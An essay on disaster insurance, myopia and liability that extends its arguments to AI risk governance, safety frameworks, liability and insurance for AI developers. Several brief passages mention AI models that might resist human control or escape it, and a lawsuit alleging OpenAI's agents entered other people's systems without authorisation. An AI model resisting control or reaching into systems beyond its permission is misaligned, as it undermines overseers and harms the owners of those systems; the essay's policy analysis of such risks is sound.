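Raising a house above flood level costs thousands of dollars upfront and saves money slowly. Most homeowners don't do this kind of work. *Long-Term Property Insurance* (Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2010) cites a survey of 1,100 adults on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Nine months after Hurricane Katrina, 83% of them had done nothing to strengthen their homes. One explanation is myopia, the tendency to count costs and benefits over too short a period.

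### Myopia, discounting and lack of cash

Suppose raising a house costs $20,000 and cuts the expected loss from floods by $2,000 a year. An owner who looks three years ahead sees a saving of $6,000 and refuses. Over 20 years the savings come to $40,000, though later savings are worth less than immediate ones, because money in hand can earn interest. If the owner discounts the future at 5% a year, the 20 years of savings are worth

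2,000 × (1 − 1.05^−20) / 0.05 ≈ $24,900

today, so raising the house is a good investment.

Discounting gives later years steadily less weight but still counts them all, while a myopic owner ignores everything after the third year. An owner who is paying 8% interest on other debts might reasonably discount at that rate. The savings would then be worth about $19,600, and refusing would not be a mistake. An owner who plans to sell in three years may look myopic but have a good reason to refuse, since house prices tend not to reflect this kind of work.

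Other owners understand the whole calculation but don't have $20,000. *Time vs. State in Insurance* (Casaburi and Willis, 2017) reports a field trial of how the timing of payment affects whether Kenyan farmers buy insurance. The company that bought their crop offered them the insurance, and about 72% took it when they could pay the premium from their harvest earnings, compared with 5% when they had to pay upfront. Most of the farmers who refused to pay upfront therefore seem to have wanted the cover. The comparison alone cannot show whether they were short of cash, gave too much weight to the present or doubted that the insurer would pay.

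### Loans for protecting a house

A loan can help owners who lack cash as well as those who are short-sighted. Borrowing $20,000 over 20 years at 5% costs about $1,605 a year, so an owner who saves $2,000 a year is $395 ahead from the first year. *Behavioral Economics of Multiperiod Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2018) recommends long-term loans as the remedy for myopia.

The owner sees that gain only if an insurer cuts the premium by $2,000. Without insurance, the $2,000 is an average saving, and in most years the owner would make the repayments and get nothing visible in return. Many insurers don't set premiums by the risk to each house, and checking what each owner has done costs money. If the interest rate were above about 7.75%, the repayments would exceed the savings.

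An owner who expects to move may also refuse a loan that runs longer than they plan to stay. The usual proposal is to tie the loan to the property, so that the next owner takes over both the repayments and the lower premium.

Some flood-protection work isn't worth doing over any horizon. Maynard and Ranger (2011), in *What role for ‘long-term’ insurance in adaptation?*, give the example of water-resistant wall plaster, which costs about £2,900 in a British home and saves £3,400 in an extreme flood. Ignoring interest, the plaster pays for itself in eight and a half years where such floods come once in ten years, but takes more than 25 years where they come once in 30. With discounting at 5%, it would never pay for itself in the 30-year case, because saving an average of £113 a year for ever is worth only about £2,270 today.

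### Experiments with longer insurance contracts

A long-term insurance contract fixes cover and its price for several years. It could keep people insured through years without a disaster, when many let annual policies lapse, and guarantee a discount for long enough to repay a loan.

Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (*Demand for fixed-price multi-year contracts*, 2015) tested whether people want such contracts. Participants in an online game, with significant real money at stake, could insure a property against hurricanes for one period or two, or leave it uninsured. When both contracts cost exactly the expected loss, more than five times as many people chose the two-period contract as the one-period contract. Demand for the two-period contract stayed high when it cost 5% or 10% extra.

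Offering a two-year policy also raised the total share of participants who insured, which suggests that those results were not only due to people who would have insured anyway switching contracts. About 62% insured when only one-year policies were available, and 73% did when a two-year policy with a 5% surcharge was added. Kleindorfer, Kunreuther and Ou-Yang (2012) report these figures in *Single-Year and Multi-year Insurance Policies in a Competitive Market*, drawing on an earlier account of the experiment.

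The total share insured therefore rose by 11 percentage points. But over 60% of buyers, or at least 44% of all participants, chose the two-year policy, so most of those who chose it would probably have bought a one-year policy if that had been the only one offered.

The longer horizon also may not have caused the increase. The price of the one-year policy went up after a hurricane, while the two-year price stayed the same, so even someone who looked carefully at both years would prefer the two-year policy if they disliked uncertain bills.

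An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the commitment's length. In *The Effect of Pre-commitment and Past-Experience on Insurance Choices*, Papon (2008) gave 64 French students €100 in each of 12 periods, with a 4% chance each time of losing it all. Full cover cost €6 a period, 1.5 times the expected loss. Students who chose every period insured 46% of their money on average, while those who had to choose for four periods at once insured 65% at the same price.

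The students who committed for longer also learned their results less often, which may partly explain why they bought more insurance. The sample was small, and Papon paid only one student in eight. It is also unclear whether the extra insurance was worth its price.

In *Demand for Multi-Year Catastrophe Insurance Contracts*, Dudek, Ulm and Noy (2021) also found that many people preferred long-term cover, but they concluded only that offering it "may" increase the number insured. Subsidies did not raise demand in their experiment. Participants tended to repeat their earlier choices, whereas real owners of flood insurance often let their policies lapse. A session at a computer is probably too short to reproduce the way people lose interest over several years.

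### Why insurers rarely sell them

If people like these contracts, insurers should be selling them. One obstacle is the capital an insurer must hold in case claims exceed premiums. Maynard and Ranger express the yearly premium as

P = E(C) + E(X) + αK

where E(C) is expected claims, E(X) is expected expenses, K is the capital the insurer holds and α is the yearly return its investors demand. Over ten years an insurer may have to pay for several disasters without being able to raise its price. In their simulation it needed about 50% more capital for a ten-year contract than for a one-year contract, and they assumed investors would want a return of 12% instead of 10%.

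Suppose a one-year policy costs $1,000, including $70 for a 10% return on $700 of capital. A ten-year contract would need $1,050 of capital at 12%, or $126 a year, which would raise the annual premium to $1,056. This 5.6% increase is close to the 5.5% in the simulation and within the surcharge that participants in the hurricane game accepted.

The simulation assumes that the insurer knows the risk and that the risk never changes. Maynard and Ranger cite a Dutch study in which climate change and new building could make flood claims up to 80% higher than expected over a five-year contract, and up to 140% higher over 15 years. No experiment suggests that customers would pay a surcharge large enough to cover the extra claims.

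British life insurers made a similar mistake when they guaranteed pension terms while interest rates were high. Rates then fell, people lived longer, and the guarantees cost the industry tens of billions of pounds.

Price regulation adds to the risk of offering long-term insurance. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, average premiums in Florida roughly doubled, and regulators limited further increases. State Farm, a large insurer, threatened to leave the state in 2009 and agreed to stay only after the regulator let it drop 125,000 policies and raise prices by nearly 15%. An insurer that fears regulators won't let it charge enough next year has little reason to fix its price for ten years.

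Customers can also leave when the contract stops suiting them. Jaffee and colleagues show this with an example. A disaster would cost $100 and has a 20% chance of happening in the first year. In the second year, the chance will turn out to be either 10% or 30%, and experts put the odds of the lower figure at 40%. The fair price for a two-year contract is

½ × (20 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30) = $21 a year

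If the chance turns out to be 10%, a rival will offer second-year cover for $10, and customers will leave. If it turns out to be 30%, they will stay, and the insurer will collect $21 for cover that costs it $30. Without an exit fee, the insurer loses an average of $4.40 per customer. A fee of $11, the difference between $21 and $10, eliminates that loss, and customers no longer save money by switching.

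Buyers may not accept these terms outside the laboratory. In a 2009 survey by the Association of British Insurers, 43% of respondents were interested in multi-year contracts, but 97% of those wanted to pay no more than for an annual policy. About 80% of them said the longest term they would want was three or five years, which is too short to recover the cost of much building work.

### Long contracts in practice

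Japan had some of the longest home insurance contracts but has moved away from them. Japan Property Central's *Home insurance policies to be shortened to 10 years* (2014) reports that the major insurers planned to cut the maximum term from 36 years to ten in 2015. Intelligent Insurer's *Japanese insurers set for agility gains on slash to policy durations* reports that they then planned to cut it to five years from October 2022. It quotes the rating agency Fitch as saying that shorter contracts would let insurers adjust prices after recent disasters. This fits the explanation that long-term contracts are rare because insurers are reluctant to offer them.

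Some business insurance contracts still run for several years. Maynard and Ranger report that commercial property contracts lasted six to eight years on average in Slovenia, Austria, Italy and the Netherlands, compared with 12 months across the EU.

The US government buys three years of flood insurance for some flood victims. FEMA may pay up to $2,400 in premiums for people who had no flood insurance when a major disaster struck, according to its *Understanding Group Flood Insurance Policies (GFIPs)*. The agency issued 6,704 of these policies in Texas after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, according to Insurance Journal (2020). When the three years end, owners must buy their own cover or probably lose federal help with repairs after the next flood. The scheme protects people during those years, but because the government pays, we can't tell from it whether they would choose a long contract themselves.

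Jaffee and colleagues think the federal flood programme should sell insurance contracts of five, ten or twenty years that stay with the house when it changes owners. They cite the American mortgage as a precedent. Until the 1930s, most mortgages lasted one to four years, after which the borrower had to repay or renew. Long mortgages became normal only after the government began to refinance and insure them.

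Maynard and Ranger think this is a poor comparison, because the risk on a mortgage usually falls as the borrower repays it, while the risk of disaster is likely to grow. But they agree that a public insurer is better able than a private one to offer long contracts, since it can draw on taxes after a bad year and has no competitors to undercut it.

### Long-term commitments on AI

If the warnings are right about the timing, short horizons are a weaker excuse for ignoring AI risk than for ignoring flood risk. At a constant rate, Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade implies about a 3% chance within three years, so even an official who looks only three years ahead should take it seriously. It is harder to keep a protection in place after people stop paying attention or a rival pulls ahead.

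Multi-year funding for government safety institutes would help counter short horizons. The US set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, but Congress funds it one year at a time, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. Britain plans departmental budgets several years ahead, which makes it easier to hire staff and start long projects, although a later government can still change the plan.

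Promises of resources inside a company are no firmer. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to four years of research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, after the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left.

Governments could also fix binding conditions in advance, for instance that a company may not release a model able to help make a biological weapon until it has put specified safeguards in place. Such conditions would be harder to undo if set by law, because a US president can revoke an executive order without Congress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

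The companies have written conditions of this kind for themselves. Their safety frameworks state which dangerous abilities they will test for and which safeguards they will then adopt. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set. But each company can revise its own framework, and the leading ones have done so:

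| Date | Company | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, shortly before releasing the first model under that standard |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for, and extended its treatment of models that might resist human control |
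| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and adopted public safety goals and regular risk reports |

Google DeepMind's revision added protection, so the freedom to revise is not always harmful. OpenAI said that if it relaxed its safeguards, it would announce the change publicly and keep them stronger than those of the rival that prompted it. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would favour less careful rivals. That may be true, but a commitment to pause needed to withstand exactly that competitive pressure.

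The 30-day wait for federal flood insurance stops people from getting coverage for a storm that is already approaching. A safety framework could instead restrict backing out, so that any change that weakens it takes effect only after six months, or applies only to models the company has not begun to train. The company could still loosen its conditions, but not for a model that was about to fail them.

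California's law does less than this. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework, but the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the two-year insurance example, the exit fee worked because it equalled what the customer would gain by leaving. A company that could earn billions from a model faces no fee for revising its framework, and the only deterrent is the embarrassment of explaining why.

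Treaties can impose a larger penalty for leaving. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in the banned chemicals with non-members, so a country that left would lose customers and suppliers. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and a statement of reasons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI treaty could restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that left, though this would have little effect on a country that makes its own.

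### Fixing the procedure and leaving the measure open

Committing to a rule for years is costly when knowledge changes quickly. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million a year and prevents $150 million of expected damage a year, but has a 50% chance of becoming useless after two years. Keeping it for ten years in either case would lose $100 million on average. Reviewing it after two years, and dropping it only if it had become useless, would gain $300 million on average.

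A review is risky because a government under pressure may drop a measure that still works. If the measure had a 10% chance of becoming useless, keeping it for ten years would gain $380 million on average, while a review that never made a mistake would gain $460 million. But locking the measure in would be better if reviewers were more than about 22% likely to drop it while it still worked. These figures are invented, but they show why people can reasonably oppose fixed rules if they expect AI to change quickly, or want them if they distrust future governments.

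A contract can partly meet both concerns by fixing the procedure for choosing a measure and leaving the measure itself open. Jaffee and colleagues propose a long-term insurance contract of this kind, whose price follows, within limits, a public index of risk that neither insurer nor customer can manipulate. Maynard and Ranger object that a variable price removes some of the security that makes a long contract attractive.

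The Montreal Protocol works similarly. Expert panels reassess the science at least every four years, and members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them. The original treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by about the end of the century. By 1992 its members had agreed to end production in those countries by 1996.

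An AI law could require independent tests of every advanced model and stricter safeguards for worse results, and a technical body could update the tests. The EU's AI Act allows some updating, since the European Commission can change the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is less flexible because regulators could only raise it.

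Such a procedure needs a measure of danger that the companies cannot control, which is harder to find for AI than for ozone. Chemists can measure chlorine in the atmosphere, but researchers disagree about which test results would show that an AI system is close to escaping human control. A law would therefore have to specify what happens when experts disagree. If existing safeguards stayed in force until the experts agreed, a company would gain nothing by prolonging the argument.

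## When the loss falls on someone else

A firm or an official can judge a danger correctly, look far enough ahead and still do too little about it, because most of the damage would fall on other people. A clearer warning won't change their decision, because they already understand the risk. The remedies for this problem change what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose.

### Voters and disaster spending

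Politicians decide how much a country spends on preparing for disasters, and they need votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote share in a county, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote.

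Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training, had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government finished the work within one presidential term. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, for example as compensation for lost crops, and not when it went to local governments for jobs such as clearing debris.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. They found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles cut damage in the following cycle by about 0.105%. Spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it was $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, and 0.105% of that is $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences also prevent damage in later cycles, though they wear out and future savings are worth less than immediate ones.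 With interest of 4% a year and wear of 6% a year, which come to 17% and 26% over a cycle, the total is

7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

This is the return on the average project, and as Healy and Malhotra point out, the best project the government has ignored would probably return less. They also apply a percentage averaged over all counties to damage concentrated in a few. A later assessment of 23 years of federally funded protective work put the saving at about $6 for every dollar spent, which is still a very good investment.

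The claim that voters don't care about preparedness is less well supported. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, in which 69% would put preventing disasters ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. Participants also rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Raising spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as raising spending on relief, even though participants were told that the governor had increased taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it.

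Favouring prevention in a survey is easy, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 referendums on disaster preparedness on the ballot. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums put on the ballot by state legislatures. With so few cases, the difference is less than one referendum, but the results give no sign that voters dislike paying for prevention.

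Both sets of findings can be true if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Everyone who took the survey learned what each governor had spent, but few people know what their county spent on storm drains. Politicians may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention.

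American voters also say they want AI safety rules, but a politician who passes them faces the same difficulty. If the rules work, no disaster happens, and voters receive no cheque to remind them who passed the rules.

### Disaster aid and mortgages

Homeowners may go without insurance because they expect the government to cover their losses. Collier, Huber and colleagues (2021), in *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance*, doubt that this is a major reason in the US, where the average federal grant for an uninsured loss is only about $5,000. For the owner with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 flood, a grant of that size lowers the expected loss from $1,000 to $950 a year, so the $800 policy is still worth buying.

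Local governments have more to gain from federal aid, because FEMA normally pays at least 75% of the cost of repairing public buildings after a major disaster. A town that spends $1 million on raising a pumping station to avoid $2 million of expected damage would save only $500,000 of its own money in repairs, so it is financially better off not doing the work. If a federal grant also covers 75% of the protective work, the town pays $250,000 to save $500,000 and has a reason to go ahead.

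A mortgage can shift the loss to a lender in a similar way. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, its owner owes $280,000, and a flood does $100,000 of damage. If the owner stops paying and gives up the house, they lose their $20,000 of equity and the lender loses the other $80,000. At a 1% yearly risk of such a flood, the owner's expected loss is $200 a year, so paying $800 a year for insurance looks like a bad deal. This calculation leaves out the cost of moving and of a ruined credit record, and in some states the lender can pursue the owner for the remaining debt.

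In *What's at Stake?*, a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, Liao and Mulder (2024) tested whether owners respond to this incentive. They used the American housing boom and bust of the 2000s, which sharply changed home equity without changing the risk of floods. Across 267 metropolitan areas, a 1% rise in house prices increased the number of flood insurance policies by about 0.3%. The effect was stronger in states where the law makes default less costly for borrowers, and in places exposed to rare but very large floods. Both patterns are what we would expect if owners are counting on the option to walk away.

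The effect is modest. If 48% of the homes in an area have flood insurance, a 10% rise in home prices would raise the share to about 49.4%. Most people who go without it must have other reasons.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. The plant's defences allowed for a tsunami of about six metres. In 2002 a Japanese government panel of earthquake experts estimated a 20% chance that a large tsunami-producing earthquake would occur somewhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan within 30 years, and about a 6% chance for any one stretch of the trench.

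In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a large earthquake off Fukushima could send water 15.7 metres high into the plant. They told a senior executive, Sakae Muto, that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. Muto asked a civil engineering society to study the method behind the estimate, and the company built no wall in the meantime. TEPCO gave its regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site to about that height and knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

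Japanese law made TEPCO liable without limit, but a company can only pay what it has. Before the accident, TEPCO's shares were worth about ¥3 trillion. Official estimates of the accident's total cost later passed ¥20 trillion. The government funded the compensation and took control of the company in 2012.

A rough calculation suggests how much this limit mattered. A 6% chance over 30 years is about 0.2% a year. Assuming every such earthquake would have caused a ¥20 trillion disaster, the expected loss was ¥40 billion a year for Japan but only ¥6 billion a year for the shareholders. A ¥50 billion wall that prevented the disaster would have paid for itself in 15 months for Japan and in about eight years for the shareholders, ignoring interest. So anyone who fully accepted the panel's estimate should have wanted the wall even if they cared only about the shareholders.

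TEPCO's executives doubted the estimate, and the limit on shareholders' losses matters more to people who have such doubts. Someone who gave the panel a one in four chance of being right would have expected the wall to pay for itself in five years for Japan but 33 for the shareholders, longer than the ageing reactors were likely to run. A former TEPCO manager also told prosecutors that executives had feared having to shut the plant during the work. Muto denied putting the work off.

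In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion in damages, but the Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in 2025, finding that the panel's estimate had not given them enough reason to foresee the disaster. A wall begun in 2008 would not have been finished in time, though watertight doors and generators on higher ground might have been.

Another company did act on a new estimate. Japan Atomic Power raised the wall protecting the cooling pumps at its Tokai plant from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local government revised its tsunami forecast in 2007. In 2011 the water there reached about 5.4 metres, and the plant shut down safely. But raising the Tokai wall was a far smaller job than the work Fukushima needed.

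### Turkey's building amnesties

Turkey tightened its building rules after an earthquake in 1999 killed more than 17,000 people. But its governments continued to grant amnesties, as they had since the 1960s, that let owners register illegal buildings for a fee. The most recent amnesty came in 2018, shortly before a general election. It required no engineering inspection and left owners responsible for their buildings' resistance to earthquakes. In 2019 Cemal Gökçe, head of the country's Chamber of Civil Engineers, warned that the amnesty would turn cities into graveyards.

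On 6 February 2023 two large earthquakes killed more than 53,000 people in southern Turkey. *Turkey earthquake: Why did so many buildings collapse?* (BBC News, 2023) quotes a city planners' representative who said that up to 75,000 buildings in the affected area had amnesties. That figure covers buildings with amnesties whether or not they fell, and many buildings with proper permits collapsed too. Nobody can say how many deaths the amnesty caused without comparing the two groups.

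No building collapsed in the town of Erzin, and its mayor said this was because he had refused to allow illegal construction. Geologists pointed out that Erzin also stands on firmer ground than the nearby towns that were destroyed.

The political incentives are clearer. An amnesty gives owners something valuable just before they vote, while the people who may die in the building include tenants, later buyers and children. When President Erdoğan campaigned in Kahramanmaraş in 2019, he boasted that the amnesty had solved the problems of 144,000 people there. The 2023 earthquakes were centred close to the city. Three months later, having promised to rebuild hundreds of thousands of homes, Erdoğan won re-election and carried most of the damaged provinces. This fits the American finding that voters reward disaster relief, although Turks were also voting on many other issues.

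### Prices, mandates and building codes

One remedy is to charge people according to the risk they take. The US federal flood programme charged many owners too little for decades, which encouraged building in dangerous places and left the programme about $20 billion in debt. Under a reform called Risk Rating 2.0, new customers have paid the full price for their own home's risk since October 2021. Since April 2022, prices for most existing customers have moved towards that level by at most 18% a year.

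The reform reduced the number of people with insurance. Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, divided American postal areas into four groups by how much prices would eventually rise, and compared each of the other groups with the one facing the smallest rises (up to 8%):

| Eventual price rise | Existing policies by October 2024 | New policies by October 2024 |
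|---|---|---|
| 8% to 34% | 5% fewer | 11% fewer |
| 34% to 94% | 9% fewer | 24% fewer |
| Over 94% | 13% fewer | 39% fewer |

Where prices were rising most, the number of existing policies fell by 17% in the poorest quarter of areas and by 10% in the richest. Some customers may have moved to private insurers, though the data don't show how many. Between December 2021 and December 2023, the federal programme lost 224,000 policies and private insurers gained 75,000, so switching could explain at most about a third of the loss.

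Higher prices could still improve protection if they persuade people to raise their houses or build elsewhere. But an owner who stays put and cancels the policy no longer pays the higher price and is still at risk. Charging everyone the full price while giving poorer households a separate grant towards it would keep the incentive to reduce risk, and fewer of those households would cancel.

Some owners cancel flood insurance even when it is still a bargain. Collier and colleagues studied homes that flood repeatedly, which make up 1% of federal policies and 25% to 30% of claims. Their owners had been paying at most 40% of the fair price when Congress decided in 2012 to raise their premiums by 25% a year. If fair cover costs $10,000, an owner paying $4,000 would pay $5,000 after the first rise, still half of what the cover is worth. About a quarter of the owners stopped insuring within two years.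 The flood programme had told these owners by letter that their rates were subsidised, so ignorance of the subsidy is unlikely to explain the cancellations.

Cancellations tended to follow bad press about the reform. But in October 2012 the programme began requiring agents to collect new details and photographs of these homes, so some owners may have left because renewing had become more trouble.

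The government can also require people to buy insurance. Gourevitch and colleagues report that in 2019, 48% of households in high-risk flood zones had flood insurance, compared with 2.2% outside them. Federal law requires it only inside the zones, and only for homes with federally backed mortgages. The requirement can't explain the whole gap, since people in the zones also face more danger, and lenders don't always enforce it. When prices rose, the number of policies fell about as much inside the zones as outside, which should not happen if most owners inside had to keep their insurance.

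A building code protects people whether or not they have thought about the risk. After Hurricane Andrew wrecked tens of thousands of badly built homes in 1992, Florida adopted a statewide code, which took effect in 2002. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used ten years of insurance data and found that the code cut windstorm losses by as much as 72%, and that each $1 it added to the cost of building saved about $6 of damage. The code does little for older houses, and Turkey's experience suggests that a code is worth much less when owners can pay to be exempted from it.

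These effects are mostly larger than those of changing how a risk is presented. Stating the chance of a flood over 30 years raised purchases by 5.7 percentage points among people in flood-prone counties, and making a cheap add-on the default raised its take-up by 23 points. If the legal requirement accounts for even half the gap between high-risk zones and elsewhere, it raises take-up as much as that default did, and for a far more expensive product. The pricing effect reduces coverage. Where 48% of households are insured, a 13% fall takes the share to about 42%, which would cancel any gain from stating the 30-year chance.

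### What an AI company can lose

The limit on what a company can lose matters far more for an AI catastrophe than it did for TEPCO. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a $10 trillion loss by half a percentage point. To society it is worth

0.005 × $10 trillion = $50 billion

A company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so to its shareholders the measure is worth only

0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion

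If the measure costs $10 billion, society would gain $40 billion from it but the shareholders would lose $7.5 billion, so a company that judged the risk perfectly would still refuse to pay for it.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this is not the main distortion among the largest developers. Trout concludes that a $20 billion claim might ruin a start-up but would not bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

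But Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that insurers will cover for one company, not because it reflects how much damage an accident could do. The argument is convincing for an accident that costs $20 billion, but no company could pay more than a fraction of the damages from one that costs $10 trillion.

Executives also care about more than shareholders' money, and human extinction would kill them too, so they have a strong reason to avoid it. But someone who expects great wealth or a place in history from building superintelligence might accept a personal risk that most of the other 8 billion people would refuse, and those people have no say in the decision.

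### Competition between companies and between states

Trout thinks competition distorts AI companies' decisions more than limited liability does. A company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts wins customers, so competition encourages that kind of safety. Customers have much less reason to pay extra for a system that is less likely to harm strangers in a rare catastrophe. Rivals can also copy published safety research for free, so each company has a reason to leave the research to others.

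The danger would remain even if every company wanted only the best for humanity. Suppose five companies each have a system that would cause a catastrophe if released, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that its own is safe. The chance that at least one releases its system is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The chance would be lower if the companies tended to make the same mistakes, as they may, since they use similar tests.

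The companies could slow down together, but competition law makes that risky. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, days after several chief executives endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. The subscribers see this public support as an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

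The suit looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because American courts require evidence that companies agreed to act together. An explicit agreement to delay new models would be easier to challenge, since competition law exists to stop companies from jointly withholding better products. The law therefore threatens the one kind of commitment that could reassure each company that its rivals would slow down too.

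American nuclear companies solved a similar problem with the government's approval, but only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they realised that the public would blame all of them for one operator's carelessness. They set up an institute that inspects every plant and presses the weak ones to improve. The industry's own insurer covers only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout regards this as a model for AI, but notes that the government's power to revoke licences backed up the institute.

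Governments also compete, and no court can enforce an agreement between them. Liu reports that at the Senate hearing on AI agents in September 2026, the Republican Joni Ernst said China would not pause even if the US did. An AI catastrophe would hurt China too, so both countries could gain from an agreement. But each would need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

Even a government that faced no rival would have too little reason to be careful. About 4% of the world's people live in the US, so an American government that counted only American lives would value preventing human extinction at about a twenty-fifth of its value to the world.

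### Making developers pay for damage

At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said the rule for AI developers should be "if you break it, you pay for it." A year earlier, he and the Democrat Richard Durbin had introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal law much as they can sue the maker of a faulty car.

Existing law gives victims some options, but judges have yet to work out how it applies to AI agents. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's law against unauthorised computer access. It wants a court order to stop the company's agents from entering other people's systems, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

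Under ordinary negligence law, victims must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Courts often judge this by what other companies in the industry do, so a careless company may escape liability if the others are careless too. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked the senators to consider strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Ohm would apply it when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

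Strict liability would make companies pay for more of the accidents they can afford, but it would not close the gap in the $10 trillion example, because the company could still lose at most $500 billion.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident reveals that a company risked a much worse one, courts would add punitive damages for that risk. If an incident that did $10 million of damage had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the company would owe an extra $1 billion. It would have to pay while both it and the courts still existed. But a judge or jury would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance, and companies might hide near misses to avoid such large damages.

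### Whether insurers can regulate AI

An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect companies, refuse to cover reckless ones and charge more for greater risk, so that companies pay for their risk every year and not only after a disaster. But insured companies may also take less care because someone else will pay, an effect economists call moral hazard.

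Trout argues that insurance could make AI safer on balance, but only if governments require the right kind. Existing policies exclude many of the worst risks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and insurers are unlikely to offer much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover voluntarily. Trout would require each of the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of this cover. They could not buy it from insurers they own, which large technology firms often use, and would be encouraged to form a joint insurer like the nuclear industry's. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not pay for the research.

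Insurers would struggle to set the price. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff point out that cyber insurers have found it hard to tell which customers are the riskiest. Trout concedes that AI will be at least as difficult, but replies that insurers can require specific precautions without knowing the exact odds, and can charge more to companies that deploy AI more widely. Even a crude price would discourage some reckless growth.

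Insurers have a mixed record on other catastrophes. They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, because they knew what to worry about. They did not anticipate the attacks of September 2001 or the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic, and responded by withdrawing cover or raising prices steeply.

A bigger weakness is that the insurer's losses are also capped. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point is worth $50 billion to society but only $10 million to an insurer that can lose at most $2 billion, which is even less than it is worth to the AI company. The insurer has good reason to prevent a $2 billion accident, but no extra reason to prevent a $10 trillion one. Trout hopes that the same precautions would reduce both risks, which is plausible for measures such as stronger containment.

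Raising the limit would not help for long. A $10 trillion loss is 500 times the most cover Trout thinks a single company could buy, and about nine times the $1.1 trillion that American property and casualty insurers hold to absorb unexpected claims.

Extinction is uninsurable for a more basic reason, since it would leave nobody to make a claim or pay one. An insurer could sell a policy against it and keep the whole premium as profit, but it would have no financial reason to inspect the policyholder's safety measures because it would never have to pay a claim.

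Trout suggests that governments charge developers premiums for the risks no insurer can cover and spend the money on safety. This would in effect be a tax on risk, which a company could reduce by becoming safer. The hard part would be setting the rate, because estimates of the risk differ so widely. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction implies a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 20,000, which for a $10 trillion loss would justify charging the industry $500 million a year. Evan Hubinger's estimate, about 1% a year, would justify $100 billion.

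## Whether the comparison with natural disasters holds for AI

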